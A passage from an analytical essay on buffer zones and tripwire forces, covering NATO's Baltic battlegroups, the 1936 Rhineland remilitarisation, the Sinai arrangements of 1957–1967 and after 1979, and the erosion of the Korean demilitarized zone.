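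The survey results are harder for Slack to answer. If attacks on troops raise support for escalation only modestly, nationalism may not constrain governments much, even if it is universal. His theory could still hold if leaders respond for their own reasons when their soldiers are killed, or if attackers overestimate the public's anger.

Even by Slack's account, a tripwire prevents only attacks that would trigger it. A determined rival can use methods short of open war, such as sabotage, blockades or armed men without insignia. Slack still considers the tripwire useful because these methods are less effective than an invasion at taking territory.

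### NATO's Baltic battlegroups

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004, but for years the alliance stationed no substantial ground forces there. NATO had said in a 1997 agreement with Russia that, given the security conditions of the time, it did not plan to base substantial combat forces permanently in its new member states. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 changed those conditions. At its Warsaw summit in 2016, NATO agreed to send four multinational battlegroups of about 1,200 troops each, one to each Baltic state and one to Poland. They arrived in 2017.

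These forces were small enough not to threaten Russia, and they put soldiers from many NATO countries in the path of an attack, but they could not delay one for long. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn, the Latvian and Estonian capitals, in about 60 hours. Critics complained that the battlegroups lacked helicopters and air defences and had not become an integrated fighting force. Russia might seize some territory, propose a ceasefire and hint at nuclear war if NATO tried to take it back.

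*Trivial Tripwires?*, by Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg, relied largely on surveys of defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe, whom the battlegroups were supposed to reassure. As Mastro summarises the findings, permanent bases and large ground deployments made countries feel safest. This is evidence about what allies want, and it can't show what would deter Russia or how Americans would react to deaths. It also fits poorly with the pair's earlier article, *Rethinking Reassurance* (2018), which argued against permanently posting thousands of American troops in Poland and recommended unmanned weapons and offshore forces instead.

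Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it much harder to accept losing territory and recovering it later. That June, Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, complained that NATO's plans would allow Russia to overrun her country, with the alliance liberating it 180 days later. At the Madrid summit that month, NATO agreed to enlarge the battlegroups "where and when required" to brigades, which usually have several thousand soldiers.

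The three Baltic states have received different commitments. Germany chose to station a brigade of about 5,000 people permanently in Lithuania, four times the size of an original battlegroup. It planned to have the brigade fully ready by the end of 2027, so on that schedule the brigade was still incomplete in late 2026. Canada planned to have up to 2,200 of its soldiers in Latvia by 2026 as the core of a multinational brigade. Britain decided to keep much of the brigade assigned to Estonia at home, ready to reinforce the troops already there.

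NATO has conceded a good deal to the critics by paying for forces in the Baltic that can fight from the first day. If the prospect of killing allied soldiers were enough to deter Russia, 1,200 troops would do as well as 5,000, and the extra cost would be hard to justify. Britain followed that reasoning in 1957, when it decided that its army in West Germany was larger than a tripwire needed to be and cut it from 77,000 to 64,000 within about a year.

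NATO has not conceded that the original battlegroups were useless. It is weak evidence for the garrisons that Russia invaded Ukraine, which had none, and has not invaded the Baltic states, because the Baltic states also have a treaty that commits the United States and other nuclear powers to their defence. NATO has also not fully adopted the critics' remedy. RAND estimated in 2016 that preventing a rapid defeat would take about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured, with air and artillery support. The war in Ukraine has since worn down much of the Russian army and changed how both sides would fight, so that figure may no longer be right. But the planned forces would still depend heavily on reinforcements, especially in Estonia, and Russia would have a reason to try to win before the reinforcements arrived.

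## Why did the Rhineland zone collapse in 1936?

The Rhineland, the German region bordering France and Belgium, had much stronger legal protection than the Korean zone. Two treaties covered it, and two great powers had promised to defend it. On 7 March 1936 Germany sent troops in anyway, and no government sent an army to remove them.

### Articles 42 to 44

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, created the zone. It covered all German land west of the Rhine and a strip 50 km wide to the east. Article 42 banned fortifications there. Article 43 banned armed forces, even temporarily, along with manoeuvres and permanent works for mobilisation. Under Article 44, any violation counted as a hostile act against all the treaty's signatories.

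At first the Allies enforced the ban down to small details. The notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section III.—Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)* record that in 1924 the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body that supervised the treaty, objected to German army musicians in the zone. In 1929 Germany agreed to reduce some of the region's railway lines to a single track and to shorten or remove 13 ramps, because students of strategy had long suspected that the lines were meant for moving troops.

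France had wanted to detach the land west of the Rhine from Germany. It settled for the zone, along with a temporary Allied occupation and promises from Britain and the United States to help if Germany attacked. The US Senate never considered the American promise, and the British one never took effect either. Britain offered a new guarantee in 1922, but the French parliament opposed it, and the next prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, refused any guarantee that was not mutual.

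The zone had two military uses for France. It kept the German army's assembly areas farther from the border, by about 100 miles (160 km) according to Parker (2011) in *The First Capitulation*, or more than five days' march for infantry covering 30 km a day. It also left western Germany undefended, so France could invade from the west if Germany attacked Poland or Czechoslovakia. Germany had more reason to resent this zone than either Korea has to resent the Korean Demilitarized Zone, since all of it was on German soil and it made a French attack easier.

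### The Locarno guarantee

In 1925 Germany accepted the zone voluntarily, in a treaty negotiated at Locarno in Switzerland. Germany promised not to attack France or Belgium, and they made the same promise to Germany. Britain and Italy guaranteed the borders and the ban on troops and fortifications. They would also have had to help Germany against a French invasion. This made it awkward to plan with either side, and the British government refused to hold military talks with the other Locarno powers about responding to a breach.

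The guarantee covered only the west. As *What's the context* (2015) explains, Germany would not guarantee its eastern frontiers, so France signed separate treaties of mutual assistance with Poland and Czechoslovakia. According to the history *Locarno 1925*, the negotiators also redrafted the main treaty to let France use force if the League of Nations decided to respond to a German attack on either country.

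Locarno had a slow tripwire and a fast one, both set out in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy*. For an ordinary breach, the complaining state had to go to the League Council. Once the Council confirmed the breach, every signatory had to come "immediately to the assistance" of the injured state. For a "flagrant" breach, they had to help before the Council ruled, but only if the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and the troops gathering in the zone made immediate action necessary. The treaty did not define "flagrant", and a reluctant guarantor could also dispute whether the other conditions had been met.

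### The guarantee weakens

The last Allied occupation troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, five years before the Versailles deadline. While they were there, the German army could not have entered without confronting them, and their deaths could have started the chain of response that Schelling later described. After they left, France would have had to invade to enforce the ban on German troops. But France had decided in 1929 to build the Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications along the German border, and its army was preparing to defend that line rather than advance beyond it.

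Many people in Britain had come to see the Versailles terms as unfair, partly because of a best-selling attack on the treaty by the economist John Maynard Keynes. By early 1936 the Foreign Office saw the zone as something to trade. One official, Ralph Wigram, suggested letting Germany remilitarize it in return for a pact against bombing and a commitment to stable borders. In mid-February the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed to the French that they negotiate the surrender of their rights there.

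Italy, the other guarantor, invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, six months after joining Britain and France in opposing further German violations of Versailles. Britain led the campaign for League sanctions against Italy, while France was reluctant to lose an ally against Germany. The two guarantors were therefore in a bitter dispute, and Germany was supporting Italy.

Germany's pretext was a mutual assistance treaty that France had signed with the Soviet Union in May 1935, which Germany argued was incompatible with Locarno. Britain, Italy and Belgium all rejected this argument. Locarno required the parties to submit disputes about their rights to judicial decision, but foreign minister Konstantin von Neurath advised Hitler against submitting this one because he feared losing the pretext. The French Chamber of Deputies approved the Soviet treaty on 27 February 1936 by 353 votes to 164.

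### March 1936

Hitler had planned to remilitarise the Rhineland in 1937 but brought the date forward and made his final decision on 1 March 1936. His generals had wanted the operation since the end of 1933, according to *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, a reassessment of their role. Neurath advised sending a small force so that the breach would not look "flagrant".

Nineteen infantry battalions entered the zone soon after dawn on Saturday 7 March, and three of them crossed to the west bank of the Rhine. The U.S. State Department and the online collection German History in Documents and Images both put the total at about 30,000 men. At the time, German officials first announced 2,000 troops and later 9,500, while the American journalist William Shirer heard in Berlin that there were about 50,000.

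That morning German diplomats delivered a memorandum declaring that Germany was no longer bound by Locarno. The U.S. Naval Institute's *German Occupation Rhineland* (1955) recounts that Hitler called the French alliance with Moscow a "clear breach" of the treaty. He was accusing France of a violation rather than claiming that changed circumstances had ended the obligation. He also offered to sign new non-aggression pacts, return to the League and create a zone demilitarised on both sides of the border, where France had just built the Maginot Line.

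On 8 March France and Belgium asked for a meeting of the League Council. The British government addressed the House of Commons the next day, and the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, spoke of bringing France and Germany together in friendship (Phillips, 2016, *Even Gentler Response From Britain*). Eden said that Hitler's action had "shaken confidence", but wanted to examine the German offers. The French Senate approved the Soviet treaty on 12 March, by 231 votes to 52.

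The Council met on 14 March and invited Germany to take part. France and Belgium introduced a resolution two days later. A German representative spent the morning of 19 March defending the move, and later that day the Council found unanimously that Germany had broken Article 43. The votes of Germany, France and Belgium did not count towards unanimity.

Under the slow procedure, this finding should have brought immediate assistance to France and Belgium. The finding had taken only twelve days, and nobody doubted the facts. But the four other Locarno powers did not even ask Germany directly to withdraw, and none of them invoked the fast procedure. The U.S. State Department notes that the powers never decided whether troops spread across several towns amounted to an "assembly" of forces.

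They instead proposed an international force on both sides of the border and a hearing at the Permanent Court of International Justice. Britain and Italy also offered France and Belgium new written pledges. Germany rejected the proposals on 24 March. The League Council put off further action that day and kept postponing the question until it stopped meeting in 1939.

### Could France have acted alone?

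General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the French army, told his government that forcing the Germans out would require full mobilisation, which would cost 30 million francs a day and might lead to a full-scale war. The war minister, General Louis Maurin, also opposed acting without general mobilisation. French intelligence had overestimated the German force, the air force was in poor condition, and investors were already moving money out of the country. The government was a caretaker administration facing an election.

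France may still have been strong enough to win despite these constraints. It had about 100 divisions on paper, each with many battalions, against Germany's 19 battalions in the zone. When German scouts reported French soldiers gathering at the border, the German war minister, Werner von Blomberg, begged Hitler to pull back. After the war, General Heinz Guderian told French officers that if France had intervened, Germany would have been defeated and Hitler would have fallen.

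Guderian was speaking with hindsight, and the popular story that the troops had orders to retreat if France reacted seems to be false. *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936* concludes that the German army never received such an order. The French might have had to fight, though they would probably have won the first battles. Their army had no option between doing nothing and mobilising the whole country, and full mobilisation looked wildly out of proportion to a small breach.

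### Was France waiting for Britain?

France offered its forces to the League on condition that Britain and Italy did the same. Georges Mandel was the only French minister who wanted to expel the Germans at once. The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, asked Britain to set out its policy as a basis for discussion. Eden refused to go first, as he told his colleagues in the British Cabinet document *Germany and the Locarno Treaty* (1936).

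This is good evidence that France would not act without Britain, but the prospect of British troops could hardly have been the reason. Britain's military chiefs thought they could send only two poorly equipped divisions, after three weeks of preparation. Flandin seems to have been more interested in a lasting British commitment to defend France, which would matter in a larger war. He got a vague statement that the two countries' security was linked, and military staff talks that Britain ended after five days.

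### Did the guarantors still believe in the zone?

Eden's approach to the French in February suggests that Britain had largely given up on the zone before Germany broke the treaty. Afterwards, the Foreign Office complained in a memorandum that Hitler had deprived Britain of a concession it could have used in negotiations. On 8 March the war secretary, Duff Cooper, told the German ambassador that the British would fight if Germany invaded France, but not over the Rhineland. Even when Eden defended the treaty in Parliament, he acknowledged that many people thought French and German territory should be treated equally (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 March 1936 vol 310 cc1435-549*, 1936).

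Some ministers also feared that enforcing the zone would produce a worse enemy, which gave them little reason to keep Britain's promise. Foreign Office minutes published by The National Archives in London record Baldwin's view that France might crush Germany with Russian help, but that this would probably only result in "Germany going Bolshevik".

Ripsman and Levy (2008), by contrast, argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected a war, but believed the military balance had already shifted in Germany's favour and wanted to delay the war until they had rearmed. On this view, Britain might have valued the zone and still thought it too dangerous to defend. Eden's February proposal fits either account, since a government that expects to lose the zone soon may try to bargain with it first.

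The best-supported explanation is that the zone collapsed because France depended on Britain, which had lost interest in the zone. France's military weakness mattered mainly because France had prepared no response between a protest and a general war, and it would not risk a general war without Britain. Britain had decided that the zone was not worth fighting for, whether out of sympathy with Germany's complaint or fear of its strength. Italy's conduct is weaker evidence of whether the guarantors believed in the zone, because Italy had a separate quarrel with the League.

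### France's eastern allies

Poland and Czechoslovakia had relied on France being able to invade western Germany if Germany attacked them. Once German troops were back in the Rhineland, Germany could fortify its western border, hold it with fewer men and send more of its army east. *Could France Have Stopped Hitler?* (RealClearHistory, 2012) excerpts an article arguing that this made Hitler much less worried about interference when he turned to Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland. Belgium then returned to neutrality, which closed another route for a French advance.

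Sakwa (2009), in *The Franco-Polish Alliance and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland*, writes that the crisis affected the "very foundations" of France's alliance with Poland. Yet Poland did not press France to fight. Its foreign minister, Józef Beck, assured the French ambassador of Polish support but told the German ambassador that Poland would do nothing, since the alliance applied only if Germany invaded France. Among France's eastern allies, only Czechoslovakia was firmly committed to joining a war over the Rhineland.

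Losing the demilitarised zone in March 1936 may have weakened the allies less than it appears to on a map. The French army would not enter the Rhineland against 30,000 German troops without mobilising the whole country, so it might not have entered quickly to help Poland or Czechoslovakia either. But before the breach Germany had to allow for a French advance, and it had less and less reason to do so as its fortifications went up.

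## Why did the Sinai buffer fail in 1967 and hold after 1979?

The Sinai Peninsula is a desert about 200 km wide between the Suez Canal and Israel. It belongs to Egypt, so any buffer there, like the one in the Rhineland, mostly restricts one state's troops on its own land. From 1957 a United Nations force stood between the Egyptian and Israeli armies on the peninsula's eastern edge. Egypt dismissed it in May 1967, and war followed within three weeks. Since 1979 a peace treaty has limited forces throughout the peninsula, and the two states have not gone to war again. The land and the states are the same in both cases, but much else had changed by 1979.

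### A force that needed Egypt's consent

Israel invaded Sinai in October 1956, and Britain and France joined in to seize the Suez Canal. All three withdrew under international pressure, and the UN General Assembly created the United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF) to supervise the ceasefire. In March 1957 UNEF took up positions in Gaza and at Sharm el-Sheikh, which overlooks the Strait of Tiran, the only sea route to Israel's port of Eilat.

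UNEF was a small force. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967), in which U Thant defended his handling of the crisis, gives its strength in May 1967 as 3,378. Only about 1,800 were available to police a line of 295 miles (475 km), which is fewer than four people per kilometre, compared with about 100 in Charap and colleagues' estimate for Ukraine. The soldiers had light weapons and could fire only in self-defence, and just 32 men held the positions at Sharm el-Sheikh. UNEF was not a tripwire force either, because no government had promised to fight if Egypt pushed it aside.

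The armies stayed apart because Egypt had informally agreed to keep its troops out of a strip along the line. By U Thant's account, it did so for more than ten years, although UNEF had no authority to restrict where Egyptian soldiers went in Egypt. Egypt sent a large force into Sinai in 1960 and then withdrew it without a war. Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, therefore overstated the case when he claimed, in a passage reprinted in The Jewish Press (2016), that the whole Sinai desert had been free of Egyptian troops from March 1957 to May 1967.

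In November 1956, an Israeli delegate warned that if Egypt could dismiss UNEF whenever it liked, it could prepare for war "behind the screen of this Force" and then send it away. The General Assembly responded by proposing to put UNEF on both sides of the line, so that neither government could remove all of it. But Israel refused to have foreign troops on its territory and kept its own forces in El Auja, a border area that the 1949 armistice had demilitarised. Egypt was therefore the only host, and the only government that could end the operation by withdrawing its consent. UN troops in Israel would have only partly solved this problem, because Egypt could still have dismissed those at Sharm el-Sheikh, on its side of the line.

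### May and June 1967

In mid-May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops against Syria. UN observers had seen no worrying concentrations, but Egypt moved its army into Sinai. On the evening of 16 May an Egyptian brigadier handed UNEF's commander, General Indar Jit Rikhye, a letter asking him to withdraw his troops from the border posts. The brigadier added that Egypt had to control Sharm el-Sheikh and El Sabha, a post in Sinai, that night. Rikhye replied that only the secretary-general could give such an order.

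U Thant told Egypt's ambassador in New York a few hours later that Egypt was entitled to withdraw its consent but could not ask UNEF to step aside temporarily or leave only part of the line. He would treat any such request as one for complete withdrawal. Egyptian soldiers occupied the El Sabha post the next day and forced UN sentries out of other posts on 18 May. Egypt's formal request to end the operation reached U Thant at noon that day. He consulted UNEF's advisory committee and agreed at about seven in the evening.

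On 22 May Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that he was closing the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel had declared in 1957 that it would regard armed interference with its ships there as an attack. That declaration was a tripwire, and nobody had tested it while UNEF was at Sharm el-Sheikh. U Thant was on his way to Cairo when he heard the news. The Security Council met on 24 May but took no action.

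Israel attacked on 5 June and had captured the whole peninsula by the time the fighting stopped six days later. By Israel's count, Egypt had massed 80,000 men and 900 tanks against it, figures Eban gave the Security Council in a speech reproduced by Beers and Politics. Most of UNEF was still waiting for transport home when the war began, and 15 of its soldiers died.

The buffer worked as a source of warning. Israel had almost three weeks between the first Egyptian demand and the war, and it used them to call up its reserves. But its economy could not spare so many workers for long, which gave Israel another reason to strike soon. Israel did not need the few extra hours' notice that a wider strip might have given it.

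### Was U Thant wrong to agree?

Eban blamed the United Nations. According to the Center for Israel Education's *June 6, 1967*, he asked what use a UN presence was if it was like an umbrella "taken away as soon as it begins to rain". A CIA summary records that later that month he compared UNEF to a fire brigade that vanishes when it is needed. But in 1956 Egypt's foreign minister had used the same image to argue that a fire brigade can't insist on staying in the house once the fire is out.

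The critics' best evidence was a private memorandum by Dag Hammarskjöld, U Thant's predecessor, who had negotiated UNEF's entry into Egypt. The New York Times published it in June 1967, and it is available in the Jewish Virtual Library as *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1957). Hammarskjöld described a seven-hour discussion with Nasser in which he threatened three times to withdraw the UN troops immediately. Nasser eventually accepted a text in which Egypt promised to be guided "in good faith" by its acceptance of the force's task. Hammarskjöld took this to mean that any Egyptian request for withdrawal would go straight to the General Assembly, and that Egypt would be breaking its agreement if the Assembly found the task unfinished and Egypt still insisted.

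U Thant answered that the memorandum was "purely private" and bound neither him nor Egypt, as JTA's *U.N. Secretary General Takes Issue with Eban on Withdrawal of U.N.E.F* reported. The UN had never shown Egypt the memorandum. He also argued that the promise of November 1956 covered only the task UNEF had then, supervising the end of the fighting. In February 1957 the General Assembly gave UNEF the job of separating the armies, and Egypt never promised to keep it there for that purpose.

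His practical case was even stronger. On 19 May he reported to the Security Council that Egyptian troops had moved up to the line before he received the formal request, and that UNEF had then lost its function as a buffer. Two of the governments that supplied soldiers quickly announced that they would take them home. Adding the question to the agenda of the Assembly session then under way would have required 82 votes, and the advisory committee had the right to request an Assembly meeting but did not do so.

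Even Hammarskjöld accepted that Egypt had an "undisputed right" to request the withdrawal. His procedure could have gained some time, and perhaps embarrassed Nasser into a compromise, but a vote in New York could not have supplied or protected 3,378 people in Sinai against the Egyptian army's wishes. U Thant's refusal of a partial withdrawal on the first evening is easier to criticise, because it left Nasser to choose between backing down and dismissing the whole force. But if the UN's account is right, Egyptian officers were already demanding Sharm el-Sheikh, the most dangerous position to give up. A smaller UNEF without it would not have kept the strait open.

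### The four zones

Israel still held Sinai when Egypt attacked in 1973 to get it back. Egypt recovered only a little of the peninsula by fighting and the rest through negotiation, first in partial withdrawals brokered by the United States and then under a full peace treaty signed on 26 March 1979. Israel agreed to leave all of Sinai within three years, and Egypt agreed to recognise Israel, open the Suez Canal to Israeli ships and accept limits on its own forces.

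The security annex to the *Egypt-Israel peace treaty* (United Nations, 1979) creates four zones. From west to east, the first three are in Egypt and the fourth is in Israel.

| Zone | Location | Forces that the annex permits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, next to the Suez Canal | One Egyptian mechanised division with up to 22,000 people, 230 tanks, 480 armoured personnel vehicles, 126 artillery pieces and 126 anti-aircraft guns |
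| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions with up to 4,000 people, light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
| C | Eastern Sinai, along the border and the Gulf of Aqaba | Egyptian civil police with light weapons, and international troops |
| D | A narrow strip inside Israel | Four Israeli infantry battalions with up to 4,000 people and 180 armoured personnel vehicles, but no tanks or artillery |

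Egypt can therefore keep 26,000 soldiers and 230 tanks in Sinai, about a third of the men and a quarter of the tanks that Eban counted in 1967. All the tanks must stay in the west, more than 100 km from Israel. Even unopposed, the 20 km/h column from the earlier examples would need over five hours to reach the border, whereas UNEF's strip had provided almost no delay.

Egyptian combat aircraft may fly only over Zone A and may not be based anywhere in Sinai. Any new airfield in the zones must be civilian. Fortifications and military installations are legal only where the annex specifically permits them.

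The treaty's limits fall much more heavily on Egypt, which accepts them across the entire peninsula, than on Israel, which accepts them on a strip a few kilometres wide. But Israel was occupying most of Sinai in 1979, so Egypt was regaining territory under these limits rather than withdrawing its army from land it held. Germany had no such reason to value the Rhineland zone.

### Observers outside the UN

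Having learned from 1967, Egypt and Israel promised in the treaty not to ask for the withdrawal of the UN personnel who would monitor the zones. Unless both governments agreed otherwise, the monitors could leave only with the approval of the Security Council, including all five permanent members, so any one of those five could keep them in place.

Libnanews' *After FINUL* explains that the UN never sent the force because there was no agreement to deploy it, so Egypt and Israel negotiated a substitute outside the UN with American help. A protocol of August 1981 created the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), with its headquarters in Rome and its military command in Sinai. The MFO runs checkpoints and patrols, inspects the zones at least twice a month, and does an extra inspection within 48 hours if either government asks. It also watches over navigation through the Strait of Tiran.

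The MFO is smaller than UNEF was, with about 1,200 soldiers and civilians from 13 countries, according to the London-based Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Neither force could stop an invasion, but the MFO has a more manageable job. UNEF had to keep two hostile armies apart, whereas the MFO checks troops and weapons against a written list of what is permitted, and the main Egyptian force is far away. The MFO also inspects the Israeli zone, which UNEF never could.

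### Agreeing to more troops

Either government can ask to review the security arrangements, but both must agree to any change. This clause became important when an Egyptian invasion of Israel stopped being the main danger in Sinai.

In 2005 Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza, leaving Egypt to control the Egyptian side of Gaza's southern border. That side was in Zone C, where Egypt could have only police. The two governments agreed that Egypt could station 750 border guards along the border to stop smuggling and infiltration. The rest of Zone C stayed closed to the Egyptian army.

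An insurgency in Sinai after 2011 required much larger changes. Egypt wanted troops and heavy weapons in places where the annex banned them, and Israel did not want jihadist groups to take over the land next to its border. According to The Media Line's *Should Israel Be Concerned About Egypt’s Massive New ‘Octagon’ Military Command Headquarters?*, Israel shared intelligence and approved temporary increases above the treaty's limits. *The iron tracks of Sinai* (Ayoub, 2026) explains that the two sides generally handled these increases through the agreed activities mechanism, with close oversight by the MFO. In November 2021 the two armies also announced an amendment that strengthened the border guard around Rafah, on the Gaza border.

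Without a way to change the limits, Egypt would have had to choose between breaking the treaty and losing control of part of Sinai. But exceptions to the limits have made violations harder to recognise. An Egyptian tank in Zone C would have been an obvious breach in 1982, but by the late 2010s it could have been there with Israel's permission, and an outsider could not tell which from a satellite photograph. Egypt and Israel can also disagree in good faith about when a "temporary" increase should end, especially once the insurgency that justified it has faded.

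### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Relations between Egypt and Israel deteriorated after the Gaza war began in October 2023. Egypt feared that Israel would drive Palestinians from Gaza into Sinai, and Israeli forces took over the Gaza side of the border with Egypt. In September 2025 Axios reported that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had asked the Trump administration to press Egypt over its military build-up in Sinai.

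Israeli officials alleged that Egypt had lengthened runways so that fighter jets could use them and had built underground facilities that might be suitable for storing missiles, according to World Israel News' *Sisi insists Egypt wants peace, while Netanyahu fears military buildup means war* (2026). Israeli intelligence had no evidence of any missiles inside. Egypt denied the allegations and said its deployments were defensive and protected its borders.

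Even if both allegations are accurate, whether they show a treaty violation depends on details neither government has published. A long runway can serve airliners as well as fighters, but basing fighters there would break the treaty. An underground depot for the permitted division in Zone A might be legal, while a missile store in Zone C would not be. In August 2026 the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat (2026) claimed that new satellite images showed underground military construction in Sinai, but even clear images of tunnel entrances would not show what was inside.

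The claim about troop numbers is vaguer. Eli Dekel, a retired Israeli lieutenant colonel who studies Arab military infrastructure, told The Media Line in 2026 that there were "four times more forces than agreed to along the border". The original annex permits no Egyptian soldiers in Zone C, so he must have been comparing the total with some later agreement, but he did not say which. It is also unclear whether he counted troops that Israel had approved.

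The MFO could settle much of this, but it reports to the two governments rather than to the public, and it does not appear to have published any findings on the runways, underground sites or troop numbers. The allegations therefore remain neither confirmed nor disproved. One Israeli official complained to Axios that the MFO had cut back its surveillance flights, which made Egyptian activity harder to check.

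The next cause of suspicion was a railway of about 500 km that Egypt is building across northern Sinai to Taba, on the Israeli border. Ayoub accepts that the line does not break the treaty, but notes that its freight trains could carry military equipment as well as minerals, and wants Israel to watch the project closely. The Rhineland's railway lines raised the same question, and Germany had to reduce them in 1929. In November 2026 Asharq Al-Awsat quoted Egypt's transport minister, Kamel al-Wazir, as saying that the line was mainly for development and that there was no need to worry about it. An Egyptian general quoted in the same article called Sinai the country's first line of defence, and his remark probably did not reassure many Israelis.

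The argument intensified in October 2026, shortly before an Israeli election. On 5 October the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, said that Egypt would lose Sinai if it attacked Israel. Info7's *Advierte Israel a Egipto de perder el Sinaí si ataca al país* reports that an Egyptian source dismissed this two days later as an empty threat intended to win votes. Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, then said Egypt had no "territorial ambitions" and called the 1979 treaty the only framework governing relations with Israel, according to Al-Monitor's *Sisi says Egypt has no ‘territorial ambitions’ after Israel’s Smotrich threatens Sinai* (2026).

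By early December neither state had renounced the treaty. The MFO had just changed commanders at a ceremony in Sharm el-Sheikh, where a New Zealand general took over from an Australian and the governor of South Sinai attended. Such handovers are routine, so this one is little evidence for or against the allegations, but it shows that Egypt was still cooperating with the observers.

### Design or interests?

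The 1979 arrangement is better designed than the one that collapsed in 1967. Its zones are deep enough to delay an attack, Egypt cannot lawfully dismiss the observers on its own, and the limits can change without a crisis. But Egypt's and Israel's interests also changed, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the peace comes from the design.

In 1967 Egypt was still formally committed to the struggle against Israel, and it would lose very little by sending UNEF away. Since 1982 it has had all of Sinai to lose. In the choice worked through earlier, the return of the territory made the settlement more valuable to Egypt, and the zones lowered its chance of winning a war. Smotrich crudely invoked the same incentive in his threat.

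American money has a similar effect. The United States gives Egypt $1.3 billion in military aid a year (Ayoub, 2026, *October 7 taught Israel a brutal lesson; Egypt is the next test*). The guarantors of Locarno had to make sacrifices only after a breach, when they no longer wanted to. Egypt, by contrast, receives its aid every year that the peace lasts and would probably lose it by attacking Israel. The threat to cut off the aid over anything smaller is less believable. On 1 October 2026, Washington waived human rights conditions on $320 million of it, citing its own security interests and Egypt's help in the conflict with Iran.

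Israel benefits from peace as well, because it no longer has to plan for a war against the largest Arab army while also facing its other enemies. Even Dekel, who thinks Egypt has always seen the treaty as temporary, doubts that the present tensions will lead to war. Egypt has to worry about conflicts in Sudan and Libya and a dispute with Ethiopia over the Nile.

These interests probably explain most of the peace. The treaty survived the assassination of the Egyptian president who signed it, the fall of his successor in 2011 and a year of rule by the Muslim Brotherhood, which had long opposed it. The annex cannot force a government to comply, so its design alone seems unlikely to have preserved the treaty through those changes. The design matters more in smaller crises. The amendment clause let the two armies deal with Gaza and the insurgency without either side breaking the treaty, though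 only because both wanted the same outcome.

Some Israelis now doubt that Egypt's interests are still the same. The JNS opinion article *This is not the country with which Israel signed a peace treaty* points to Egypt's economic troubles and its growing ties with Turkey, Qatar and China, which could make it less dependent on Washington. If a future Egyptian government wanted a confrontation, the MFO could not keep Egypt's army out of Zone C, just as UNEF could not hold El Sabha. But that government would have to move its tanks across more than 100 km of open desert, and it would risk losing both American aid and the Sinai.

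## How do zones erode while their agreements remain in force?

Egypt and Israel have mostly kept the Sinai limits up to date by agreeing to change them. In Korea and on the Golan Heights, the written rules have stayed the same, but the armies have departed from them. North Korea has gradually fortified its side of the Korean zone since 2024. Israel occupied the Golan buffer zone after the Syrian government fell in December 2024. Nobody has formally replaced either agreement, and international officers still monitor both zones.

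### 1,292 markers

Every rule in the Korean zone depends on knowing the location of the Military Demarcation Line, which runs for 248 km through the middle. After the 1953 armistice, 1,292 markers showed its course, on average one every 190 metres. Most have since decayed or disappeared. VOA's *Why a mine blast in Demilitarized Zone fuels tensions between the Koreas* gives the South Korean military's count of about 200 still identifiable. Bahk (2026), in *North Korea's border fortification raises questions over DMZ buffer role*, gives a defence ministry figure of about 250 still in place.

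Even the higher figure leaves only about one marker per kilometre, and mapmakers have to decide how to join the remaining markers. Suppose a lost marker stood 30 metres south of the straight line between the two nearest remaining markers. A map that joins those two directly moves the boundary 30 metres north at that point. A soldier 20 metres north of the lost marker's position would be in the South on that map and in the North on an older one.

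At least two maps of the demilitarized zone are in official use. The South Korean military uses an American map from 2004, while the United Nations Command, the US-led body that administers the southern half of the zone, uses its own mapping project from 2016. VOA reports that a task force is trying to reconcile the two, and that North Korea may use a third interpretation. The zone's outer edge is also uncertain. According to The Korea Times' *Key gov't-led DMZ projects remain stalled as UNC denies clearance*, the UN Command remeasured the southern boundary and claimed jurisdiction over part of a history museum that has some doors opening into the zone.

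### The 2018 agreement and the "two hostile states"

In 2018 the two Koreas signed a military agreement to reduce tension along the border. It set a no-fly zone, which also applied to drones, extending 10 km from the border in the western half of the peninsula and 15 km in the eastern half. South Korea suspended part of the agreement in November 2023, after the North launched a spy satellite. The North then abandoned the agreement, and the South suspended the rest in June 2024.

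The armistice remained in force after the 2018 agreement ended, and the UN Command still controlled who entered the zone. South Korean researchers had been entering since 2020 to study wildlife, forests and lost villages, as part of a plan to turn the area into a peace zone. The UN Command stopped admitting them in May 2024. When Seoul tried to resume the projects under a new president, the Command refused, saying the 2018 agreement was no longer valid, The Korea Times reports.

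North Korea's aims had changed by then. Its leader, Kim Jong-un, had redefined relations with the South as those between "two hostile states". He ordered the army to cut all road and rail links and build physical barriers (Teo, 2026, *DMZ blast exposes heightened dangers along North Korea-South Korea border*). Since April 2024 his soldiers have cleared land, laid mines, and built fences, anti-tank barriers and military roads along the line. By August 2026 they had finished about 90% of the clearing and, depending on the area, 30 to 60% of the fences and minefields. The South Korean military expects them to finish around 2028.

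The 1953 line marked where two armies had stopped fighting, and a peace settlement was supposed to follow. North Korea now calls the line its border, and having given up on removing it, has much more reason to build a fence along it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul proposes talks with Pyongyang over disputed MDL, but response unlikely* quotes an October 2026 statement by Kim Yo-jong, which says her brother wants it to be "a permanent line never to be crossed".

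### Does a fence break the armistice?

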